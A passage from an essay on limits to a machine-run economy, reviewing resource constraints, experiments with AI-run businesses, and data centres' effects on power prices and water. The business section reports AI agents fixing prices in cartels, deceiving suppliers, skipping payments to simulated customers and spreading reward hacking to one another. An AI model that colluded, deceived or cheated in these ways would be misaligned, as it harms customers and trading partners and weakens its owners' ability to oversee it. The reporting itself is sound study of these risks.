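**Farmland.** A solar-powered machine economy would need land for panels. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that the world uses 18 terawatts (TW) of energy and that covering all its land with solar panels would supply about 6,000 TW. Meeting today's energy use would therefore take 0.3% of the land. Roughly a sixth of the land is barren, mostly desert, and panels there could supply about 1,000 TW, which is 56 times present use, or 5.8 doublings.

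Covering all the land would take only another 2.6 doublings. An industry that doubled every year could fit within the deserts for nearly six years, then cover every field on Earth in less than three more. People could lose some farmland and still eat, since about two-thirds of it is pasture, but herders depend on that pasture.

Metals could slow the machines before that. The same post calculates that tin would run short at around 1,000 TW. Part 1 estimates that in an economy ten times today's size, miners would be working such poor copper ore that most of the remaining copper would be locked inside ordinary rock, where extracting it takes at least a hundred times the energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and neither aluminium nor iron is likely to run out.

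**The climate.** Part 1 estimates that there is enough oil to build a second economy the size of today's but not enough for five. Coal would last much longer, and burning it would overheat the planet first. By the Global Carbon Project's 2025 estimate, the world can emit about 25 more years' worth of carbon dioxide at the current rate and still have an even chance of staying below 2 °C of warming. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so what matters is the total emitted rather than the amount in any one year. With B as the number of years' emissions left and T as the doubling time, the formula becomes

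years = T × log₂(1 + 0.69 × B / T)

If emissions doubled every year, the 25-year budget would be gone in about 4.2 years. Warming of 2 °C would harm a great many people but would not drive humanity extinct. Companies could also switch to clean electricity, which Binder expects to lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

**Waste heat.** Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. Nuclear power, fossil fuels and solar power beamed from space all add heat that the Earth's surface would not otherwise receive. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, or about 1,900 TW over the whole planet, and eventually causes around 3 °C of warming. Waste heat would have the same effect once energy use reached 105 times its present level, which would take 6.7 doublings of energy use.

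Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* calculates that energy use would reach 2,000 TW in 2225 if it kept growing at its past rate. If it doubled every year, it would reach that level in about seven years. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat than fusion for the same power, because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but dark panels absorb more of it than pale sand does. If they absorbed an extra 50 watts per square metre on average, covering the world's deserts with them would have about two-thirds of the warming effect of doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide.

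**Air pollution.** The World Health Organization finds that 99% of people already breathe air that exceeds its pollution guidelines, so there is no room for growth. Dirty air shortens lives without killing everyone, and filters and electric machinery can cut much of the pollution. But if a coal-burning production web doubled every year and nobody enforced limits, its emissions would rise tenfold in a little over three years.

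### Whether the oxygen could run out

Of the resources that run out in Critch's stories, atmospheric oxygen is the least likely to do so in reality.

*Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology* (2021) puts the oxygen in the air at 37,125 petamoles. A petamole (10¹⁵ moles) of oxygen gas weighs 32 billion tonnes. According to the Scripps O2 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, burning fossil fuels used up 0.917 petamoles in 2005. At that rate the oxygen would last about 40,000 years. Fuel burned between the start of the industrial era and 2005 had removed about 0.1% of the oxygen in the air.

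Exponential growth could shorten 40,000 years to a couple of decades, but the fuel would run out before the oxygen did. The geochemist Wallace Broecker made this argument in 1970, and later measurements have confirmed it. Burning all the fossil fuel that might ever be recovered would use about 580 petamoles of oxygen, or 1.6% of the atmosphere's total. If all plants and all the organic matter in soil and permafrost decayed, that would use another 435 petamoles, or 1.2%. For someone at sea level, losing both amounts would reduce the oxygen in each breath about as much as moving 230 metres uphill.

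A 2015 forecast predicted much larger losses, but it extended a curve through recent measurements and ignored the limit on fuel. Broecker's *Et tu, O2?* describes how people ran short of oxygen in Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat where bacteria in the rich soil used oxygen faster than the young plants produced it. After 16 months the air was 14% oxygen, compared with the normal 21%, and trucks had to bring in more. But the building held very little air for the amount of life inside it. Its plants could produce in one year as much oxygen as its air contained, whereas the Earth's plants would need about 2,000 years to produce as much as the atmosphere contains.

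Making metal could hardly deplete the oxygen either. Smelting iron takes oxygen out of the ore, and rust later puts the same amount back into the iron. To use up much of the atmosphere's oxygen, machines would have to dig up and oxidise the carbon scattered through ordinary sedimentary rock, very little of which is worth mining. Machines might remove the oxygen deliberately to stop their parts from rusting, but that would no longer be an unintended result of competition. The stories make more sense if "oxygen" stands for breathable air, which pollution could ruin.

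### Which limit comes first

The table applies the two formulas to each limit. The carbon row assumes that industry keeps burning fossil fuels, and the waste-heat row assumes that industry gets its energy from nuclear power or from space.

| Limit | Room for growth | Years if industry doubles every year | Every 5 years | Every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry takes all the spare fresh water | 13 times present use | 3.7 | 19 | 93 |
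| Carbon budget for 2 °C runs out | 25 years of present emissions | 4.2 | 11 | 19 |
| Solar panels fill the deserts | 56 times | 5.8 | 29 | 145 |
| Waste heat matches a doubling of carbon dioxide | 105 times | 6.7 | 34 | 168 |
| Solar panels cover all land | 333 times | 8.4 | 42 | 210 |
| Oxygen falls by a third | Not enough fuel | Never | Never | Never |

These periods begin when machine industry is as large as all of today's industry. A production web that started at 1% of that size would need 6.6 doublings to reach it. If it doubled every year, it would use up the spare water after about ten years and fill the deserts after about twelve. If it doubled every 25 years, the water would last more than 250 years, and there would be plenty of time to pass laws.

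Air pollution would probably do serious harm first, followed by climate change if the companies burned coal. Shortages of water for crops would come next, then loss of farmland, then waste heat. Losing farmland seems the most dangerous of these for human survival. People with enough energy can purify water and cool their homes, but growing food for eight billion people indoors would be much harder.

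The stories' assumption that growth could strain resources humans need is therefore physically reasonable, but only if growth is far faster than any on record and automation is nearly complete. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, so production could grow 20-fold before running short of labour. That is 4.3 doublings, enough to exhaust the spare water but not to fill the deserts.

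### The fast story's factories

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a fast version of its scenario in which machines assemble a factory in about six hours, and the factory then produces five more every day until it runs out of resources. If the old factories keep working, the total multiplies by six each day. One factory becomes 36 after two days and about 2.2 billion (6¹²) after twelve, when dividing Earth's land equally would give each less than seven hectares. After fourteen days there would be 78 billion, with about 1,900 square metres each.

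A shortage of energy would stop sixfold daily growth almost immediately. Part 4 describes the lightest solar power system that seems buildable, a plastic film that rolls out over the ground and lasts a year. With today's manufacturing processes, the film and its nearby wiring would take 1.7 days to generate the energy used to make them. If every process used the least energy that chemistry allows, it would still take 0.4 days. The film could then produce at most two and a half copies of itself a day, with no energy left for robots, chips or buildings. Sixfold growth requires each factory to build five complete factories a day. The first few factories could draw power from the existing grid, but their growth would overwhelm it within days.

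Industrial processes also take time. Refining copper electrically takes about a week, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, one of the fastest times ever for a large plant. Space is also a problem, because factories in the middle of a built-up area have no empty land beside them and would have to send parts farther and farther to the edge as the area grew.

Part 4 finds that the energy supply, including storage, long-distance power lines and the plants that make the equipment, could double every ten days to a month at best. Growing from one factory to two billion takes 31 doublings, or between ten months and two and a half years at that pace. Robots and chips would probably multiply more slowly than solar panels. At Binder's four to eight months per doubling, the same 31 doublings would take 10 to 21 years.

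The factories in the story would have to double about every nine hours. Some algae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or smelt steel. Part 4 does not rule out energy production that doubles every few days if microscopic machines did all their work locally. That scenario would be closer to "gray goo", which Critch mentions as an even faster variant, than to a web of companies trading steel and robots. Ordinary factories could still fill the planet, but over years rather than days.

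### Room to expand

If factories needed a tenth as much energy for the same output, output could double 3.3 more times before reaching the same limit. Chips and software may well improve by that much, but heavy industry can't. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, so efficiency gains would allow only about one more doubling of their output.

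The oceans cover about 2.4 times as much area as the land, so filling them with floating panels would allow 1.8 more doublings. The oceans could also supply fresh water. Desalination takes about 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so drinking water for everyone on Earth would need about a thousandth of the world's electricity. Replacing all irrigation water would take more than a quarter of it, not counting the energy to pump the water inland. An economy several times the size of today's could easily spare that much power, but farmers who had lost their income could not pay for it.

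Space has by far the most room for growth. The sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, enough for another 31 doublings of energy use, and machines in orbit could radiate their waste heat away from the planet. But as long as launching a factory costs more than outbidding farmers for land, companies have a reason to build on farmland first.

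## Experiments with AI-run businesses and markets of AI agents

A production web would need companies that can run themselves for years. So far, researchers and startups have put AI agents in charge of vending machines, a shop, a café and some small online businesses, and most of these have lost money.

### Simulated vending machines

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, haggles, chooses stock and sets prices, and is scored on its final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average score, about $15,500, or a profit of roughly $41 a day.

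Newer models do not always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than its predecessor. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its vending machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. Andon Labs suspects a memory problem. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and Opus 4.8 wrote so much while reasoning that it had to condense its records more than twice as often as its predecessor.

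In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. hugobowne, in *Andon Labs*, quotes instructions for one such test that threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. The threat is a small-scale version of the pressure in Critch's stories, where companies that fall behind disappear.

Agents often fixed prices. Futurism describes a Claude model that organised a cartel, raised the price of bottled water to $3 and steered its competitors to expensive suppliers. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a later game in which three models all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

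Customers in the Arena nearly always choose the cheapest machine. If all three agents had kept the agreement, each would have made 65 cents on a third of the bottles, or about 22 cents per bottle sold at the location. By charging $2.14, Sol could make 64 cents on nearly every bottle, almost three times as much. Critch suggested that groups devoted to production would find it easy to cooperate. These agents reached agreements easily, but Sol's lasted only until Sol could profit by breaking it. One cartel that Opus 4.8 joined held while it charged about 34% more for its main drinks.

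How often agents collude depends on the model. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among three newer models, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

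The models were told to make money, so none of this is drift away from the owner's wishes. It looks more like what the obedient garden assistants did when they drained the shared well. The results also give little support to the idea that competition rewards the worst conduct. Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in its five Arena runs, and it finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which never accepted such a proposal. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less, but it lost money by being swindled and running out of stock, not by being honest.

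The models often identify their environment as a simulation, and this affects their behaviour. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. An agent that cheats simulated customers might treat real ones better, but it might also fail to notice when customers are real.

### Simulated markets and shared resources

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which some AI agents shop for people and others sell for businesses such as restaurants. Every model in the study strongly favoured the first offer it received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

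The shopping agents' tendency to take the first offer is the best experimental support for Grey and Segerie's story of a steel company whose purchasing software ends up buying only from suppliers that answer in seconds. But delays cost the steel company money, whereas the shopping agents took the first offer even when waiting would have served their customers better. A company that noticed its software doing this could tell it to collect quotes for an hour before choosing.

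*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Piatti, Jin and colleagues, also tests whether agents use up a resource they share, using a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit. The agents can catch 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If they try to catch 12 each, the lake recovers to only 80 tonnes after the first month and 40 after the second, and it is empty in the third.

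Most of the models used up the shared resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to one another and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Those models are now old, but better reasoning does not automatically fix the problem. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a related game, in which agents decide how much to contribute to a common fund, and found that models trained to reason at length cooperated less than some models without that training.

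GovSim probably makes restraint look easier than it would be in a production web, because its agents play fishers who lose their own income when the fish are gone.

### Trading real goods

Anthropic and Andon Labs moved from simulations to a real office shop in 2025. Anthropic saw a small vending business as a good first test of whether AI could manage and acquire economic resources. The first shopkeeper, a version of Claude called Claudius, lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

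For the second phase, described in *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the profits may have come in spite of Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. An AI supervisor built on the same model is therefore a poor substitute for a board that thinks differently from the AI running the business.

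People kept the business out of trouble. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It had to check with a person before paying for stock, and people delivered the goods and filled the shelves. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters who took over a machine talked the agent into giving away its entire stock.

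Claudius departed from its owner's wishes by being too kind to customers, which Anthropic attributes to the model's training to be helpful. This is almost the opposite of the fault in the production-web stories, where companies stop caring about people. But the instruction to make a profit did not override habits the model had acquired in training, and different training could produce less friendly habits.

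In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents represented both buyers and sellers. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent then had $100 to spend. The agents bargained in ordinary language for a week without consulting anyone. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard of the same model the buyer already owned. People then met to exchange the goods.

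Those deals came from a market in which everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also ran two markets in which each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, though no goods were exchanged in these. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the buyer's advantage was roughly 12%. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

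The people with the weaker agent did not notice, and rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference.

The volunteers were colleagues trading things they could do without, so the stakes were low, but Project Deal shows one way the proceeds of an automated economy could shift without theft or a change in the law. A household that bought everything through a weaker agent might pay somewhat more each time without any single deal seeming unfair. Someone would have to compare prices across many households to reveal the loss.

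### Businesses without human managers

Fifteen online businesses run by AI agents have come closer than Claudius to operating without people. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards, email and web hosting, and worked without human help.

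All 15 businesses lost money. One, a same-day printing service for funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business, largely because it spent so little, and an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it.

An earlier model from the same family leads Vending-Bench 2. The results may differ because simulated customers come to the vending machine, while whoever runs a new website has to find them. However, 77 hours is very little time, and many businesses run by people would also be losing money three days after starting.

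The startup Skyfall AI avoids having to find its first customers by buying businesses that already have some. In July 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) described its plan to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and let AI run much of it, with less and less human involvement. By November it owned three businesses, all run by a network of agents called Steve. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that monthly revenue had risen 127.7% at one business and was 3% below its level at purchase at another, while the third was too new to judge.

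These figures come from Skyfall AI and measure revenue rather than profit. Without a similar human-run business for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the growth Steve caused. The second business's result may be just as impressive, since Skyfall AI says that business's revenue had been falling for five years before it stabilised.

A human owner still sets Steve's goals and approves the most important decisions. Software checks each proposed action against a list of rules, then blocks it, asks for approval, or lets it run with or without notifying the owner. An owner might allow refunds of up to $30 automatically and review anything larger. The boards in Critch's argument about check-ins must choose between supervising everything and supervising nothing, and this arrangement gives them an option that takes less effort than supervising everything. But Steve also rewrites its own code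 and learns some of the rules from experience, so an owner who stopped reading the rules might gradually lose track of what needs approval.

### A shop and a café

Andon Labs' two best-known businesses have physical premises. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found human attendants greeting customers and filling shelves. Fortune reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

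In August 2026, several news outlets reported that Luna had fired a worker, though people started, guided and completed the process. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) says that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. Andon Labs asked Luna to compare the attendance records with the store's policies. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. People then reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

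The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026, managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Human baristas prepared and served the food. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of it on setup.

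Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of workers. On some days it didn't order bread in time, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. According to an Andon Labs account quoted by Willison (2026), it also ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. When staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they said the eggs would probably explode.

By November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. A café that sells so little could not pay a human manager either, so this is weak evidence that a person would have done better.

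Mona and Luna can complete many management tasks, including some that involve landlords, officials and job applicants, but they are much worse at remembering what they have already done. Andon Labs blames the duplicate orders on the limited amount of text the model can hold at once, as it did with Opus 4.8's strategy notes. Better memory could fix much of this fairly soon, but people would still have to do physical work such as making sandwiches. Of the trials with real customers, only the online businesses, which had no goods to move, ran without human workers.

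### How much of an edge automation gives

The shop and the café have too few customers to show whether automated firms would drive slower ones out of business. Software companies are better evidence because they have automated far more of their work. In a study covered by MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

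A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves every other step unchanged. If coding is a fraction f of the work in a release, the number of releases grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f / 2.8)

This equals 1.3 when f is about 0.36. Coding would then be a little over a third of the work, and the rest would be jobs such as testing and deciding what to build. Even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%. The calculation is crude because it compares the highest figure for coding with the overall figure for releases, and because more code does not always mean faster progress.

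A slower rival could survive for years against a company that releases 30% more software, especially if customers don't want the extra releases. These findings are therefore evidence that events would unfold more slowly than in Critch's stories. They are weaker evidence against the outcome, because the faster company's advantage grows steeply as machines take over the remaining steps, as in Pistillo and colleagues' argument about the slowest stage. The pressure on slower firms might therefore seem mild for a long time and then increase quickly.

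### Whether objectives drift through contact

Companies in a production web deal mostly with one another, so it matters whether AI agents learn bad behavior from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks.

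Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If the neighbour caused that whole difference, an act of cheating that three other agents could see would lead to about 1.3 more on average, and cheating would spread. An act that only two could see would lead to about 0.8 more, and cheating would tend to die out. Limiting how many agents see one another's work could therefore do much to stop cheating from spreading.

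This is the best evidence so far for a weak premise in Critch's argument about small errors, that most of them push in the same direction. Imitation can make them do so. For example, an automated mine that learned from its customers to falsify safety reports could pass the practice on to its suppliers.

However, cheating on a task is different from acquiring a new goal. Vaid's agents found an easier way to get credit, and many employees would do the same if they saw a colleague get away with it. A company might also be able to undo the change by restarting its agents without the record of what their neighbours did. Undoing it would be much harder if the company used those records to train the next version of the software.

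Anthropic's staff sometimes found that the AI agents Claudius and Seymour Cash had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of discussing snacks. Nobody had rewarded them for this, and neither had seen the other get away with cheating. Anthropic eventually stopped it with firmer instructions, which was easy because someone read the messages in the morning and noticed the problem.

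### Why no trial has tested a closed loop

Every real business in these trials sold to people. Mona buys bread from human-run wholesalers, and Claudius depended on people to restock its fridge. Both businesses would close without their human customers, so the trials cannot show what automated companies would do once they no longer needed human customers or workers.

Experiments in which agents trade with each other have come a little closer to the production-web scenario. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for supplies, but the final buyers of the drinks would still have been simulated members of the public. In Project Deal, agents negotiated both sides of every trade, though each agent acted for a person with things to buy or sell, such as a bicycle. No one in that market made anything, so the market could not have replaced its own supplies.

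A simulation could come closer to the production-web scenario. Researchers could give agents a steelworks, a power station and a robot factory that can supply one another, then let the share of income from sales to people shrink. They could see whether the agents kept expanding, paid the money out to their owners or asked what the extra steel was for. This would test the agents' decisions but not the physical work.

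## Data centres and the competition for electricity, water, land and clean air

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, are the closest current example of machines competing with people for resources. They draw on the same power stations and reservoirs as nearby households, and their owners can usually pay more. Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production, according to the International Energy Agency's April 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

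### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. World consumption was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres used about 1.7% of it. The agency's April report projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world demand, and in November the agency projected 1,000 TWh for the same year. The 2025 figure is an average of 55 gigawatts (GW), about 0.3% of all the energy the world uses.

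Electricity use by all data centres grew 17% in 2025. At that rate, their annual use would match the whole world's 2025 use in about 26 years. Use by AI-focused centres grew 50%, a rate that would double it every 20 months. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people are turning to video generation and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text question.

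World totals don't show how concentrated data centres' electricity demand is. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, put the data-centre share of US electricity at about 4.5% in 2024 and cite projections of 9–17% by 2030. In Virginia the share is already above 20%.

### What households pay in the PJM region

Virginia belongs to the largest US power grid, which PJM Interconnection operates across 13 states. PJM holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available in a future year, and customers pay for this capacity as well as for electricity. Every power station receives the same price, so when new demand raises that price, existing customers pay more for the capacity they already needed. Suppose a region needs 100 units of capacity at $10 each, and a data centre needs five more, which raises the price to $15. The data centre's owner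 pays $75, but everyone else's combined bill rises from $1,000 to $1,500.

Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor, estimated what the auctions would have cost without data centres. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres, along with $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four auctions.

Customers are paying partly for data centres that don't exist yet. Such data centres accounted for about $6.2 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction, according to Utility Dive. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 state consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centres from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions unnecessarily.

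In the first half of 2026, data centres raised capacity prices enough to add $11.11 to the cost of each megawatt-hour of wholesale power, or about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more if its supplier passed on the full amount.

Some news outlets blame data centres for much more in their headlines. E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026) covers the first quarter, when wholesale costs were almost 76% higher than a year earlier. Over the first half of the year, costs rose by about $38 per megawatt-hour, and data centres' effect on capacity prices explains at most 29% of that. About $23 of the rise came from the price of electricity itself, which was exceptionally high in January. Data centres probably pushed up that price too, but as Utility Dive (2026) notes, the monitor's figure does not include that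 effect.

Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, estimated how data centres affected US electricity prices by modelling which power stations would have run each hour from 2021 to 2025 if data centres had used no power. They found that data centres raised wholesale prices by 2–6% nationally and by more than 10% in the region that includes northern Virginia. In Texas, which has the second-largest concentration of data centres, the increase was under $1 per megawatt-hour, probably because the state has led the country in building new supply.

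Over the whole period, data centres raised power producers' revenue by $12.6 billion more than they raised producers' costs. A little over half of that came from regions where regulators tie prices to costs, and Kay and colleagues expect it to return to customers there eventually. The rest, in other regions, was a lasting transfer from electricity buyers to producers.

### Why new demand can also lower bills

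Watten and colleagues estimate that data centres lowered average US household electricity rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. This can happen because a grid has large fixed costs, which new customers help to pay.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, each using 4 cents of fuel. Its average cost is 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 200 million kilowatt-hours and the fuel cost rises to 4.5 cents, the average falls to 12.8 cents. But if the utility also has to spend an extra $40 million a year on power stations and lines to serve the data centre, the average rises to 16.2 cents.

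Simply comparing power prices across states could mislead, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fibre-optic cables mostly follow those highways, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centres for reasons that had little to do with present power prices. The plan predicts data centre locations fairly weakly, but a statistical test designed for weak predictors still ruled out a price increase. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies largely fund.

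This result is compatible with the others. Kay and colleagues held the set of power stations fixed, so their model leaves out any that companies built because of the new demand. Watten and colleagues allowed for new construction, but their data end in 2024, before the first of PJM's expensive auctions took effect in June 2025. Their method also compares states, while PJM's auctions spread costs across many states, so a data centre in Virginia can raise bills in Ohio. They found no statistically significant effect on neighbouring states, but that test was even weaker.

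Other research also suggests that PJM is different. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research linking growing demand to smaller rate increases, except in the PJM region. It also cites a Georgia Tech paper that found that rates rose slightly, on average, across some US counties after their first data centre arrived. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of turbines and transformers, or slow permits, could reverse their result.

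In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled 371 data centre projects announced in Texas, which would draw 38.9 GW by 2030. They estimated that, with 2023's weather, the projects would raise the cost of household electricity between May and October by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and new transmission lines for the rest.

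Developers will probably not build everything they have announced, but in the model, a quarter of the announced demand still produces about 60% of the increase in wholesale prices. Nationally, Kay and colleagues project that wholesale prices could rise by about 20% by 2028 with moderate construction, and by 50% if developers finish every project on time and run it at full power.

### Slow supply and the remedies tried

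The forecast of data-centre demand that PJM uses in its auctions rose from 7.9 GW in the 2024 edition to 21.5 GW in the 2026 edition. A new power station can wait more than five years for a grid connection. Power Magazine reports that PJM's latest auction fell 6.8 GW short of the supply needed for reliable service, even at the highest price regulators allow. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026) reports that PJM expects peak demand to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030, and finds that obstacles outside the market are holding back new supply. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case, the region would run short of power on more than 13 days a year.

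So far, the authorities have planned to protect households in a power shortage by cutting supply to data centres and other large users first. The US Department of Energy gave PJM permission to curtail these users' power during a heat wave in May 2026, according to Energy Central. In July, PJM proposed a register of large users whose power it could cut in future shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). In the production-web stories, by contrast, the factories keep running while people go without.

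Deciding who should pay has been harder. In March 2026 seven technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centres. The PJM Legislators Collaborative (2026) wants binding rules that keep large new data centres out of the main auction until they bring their own capacity. Monitoring Analytics would make them buy capacity in a separate auction. In 2025 Ohio's regulator chose a special tariff that makes new data centres on the utility AEP Ohio's network pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. The utility's queue of proposed projects then shrank from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests much of the demand had been speculative.

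Some developers are building their own gas-fired power stations. In Zhou and colleagues' model, allowing gas plants beside the data centres cuts the increase in Texas household costs from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the increase would be 1.87 cents if data centres contributed nothing to the shared cost of transmission. The International Energy Agency expects 15–27 GW of such plants worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States, but finds that, to be reliable, a site needs 30–70% more generating capacity than the demand it serves. These developers also compete with utilities for turbines, and turbine orders rose 70% in 2025.

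### Water: small national totals and thirsty towns

Figures for water use can measure either withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source, or consumption, which is the part not returned. A power station that takes a million litres from a river and returns 980,000 has consumed only 20,000. Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, so they consume most of what they withdraw.

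Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed roughly another 800 billion. Together, these amounts are less than 1% of the roughly 100 trillion litres that US irrigation consumed in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey.

Data centres' water use can be a much bigger problem for a single town. In The Dalles, a small city in a dry part of Oregon, Google's data centres used about 1.3 billion litres of water in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total. The figure became public only after a legal dispute between the city and a newspaper. The city had already negotiated a deal in which Google would pay about $28.5 million towards the water system. The money pays for pipes and wells, but it doesn't increase the amount of water in the region.

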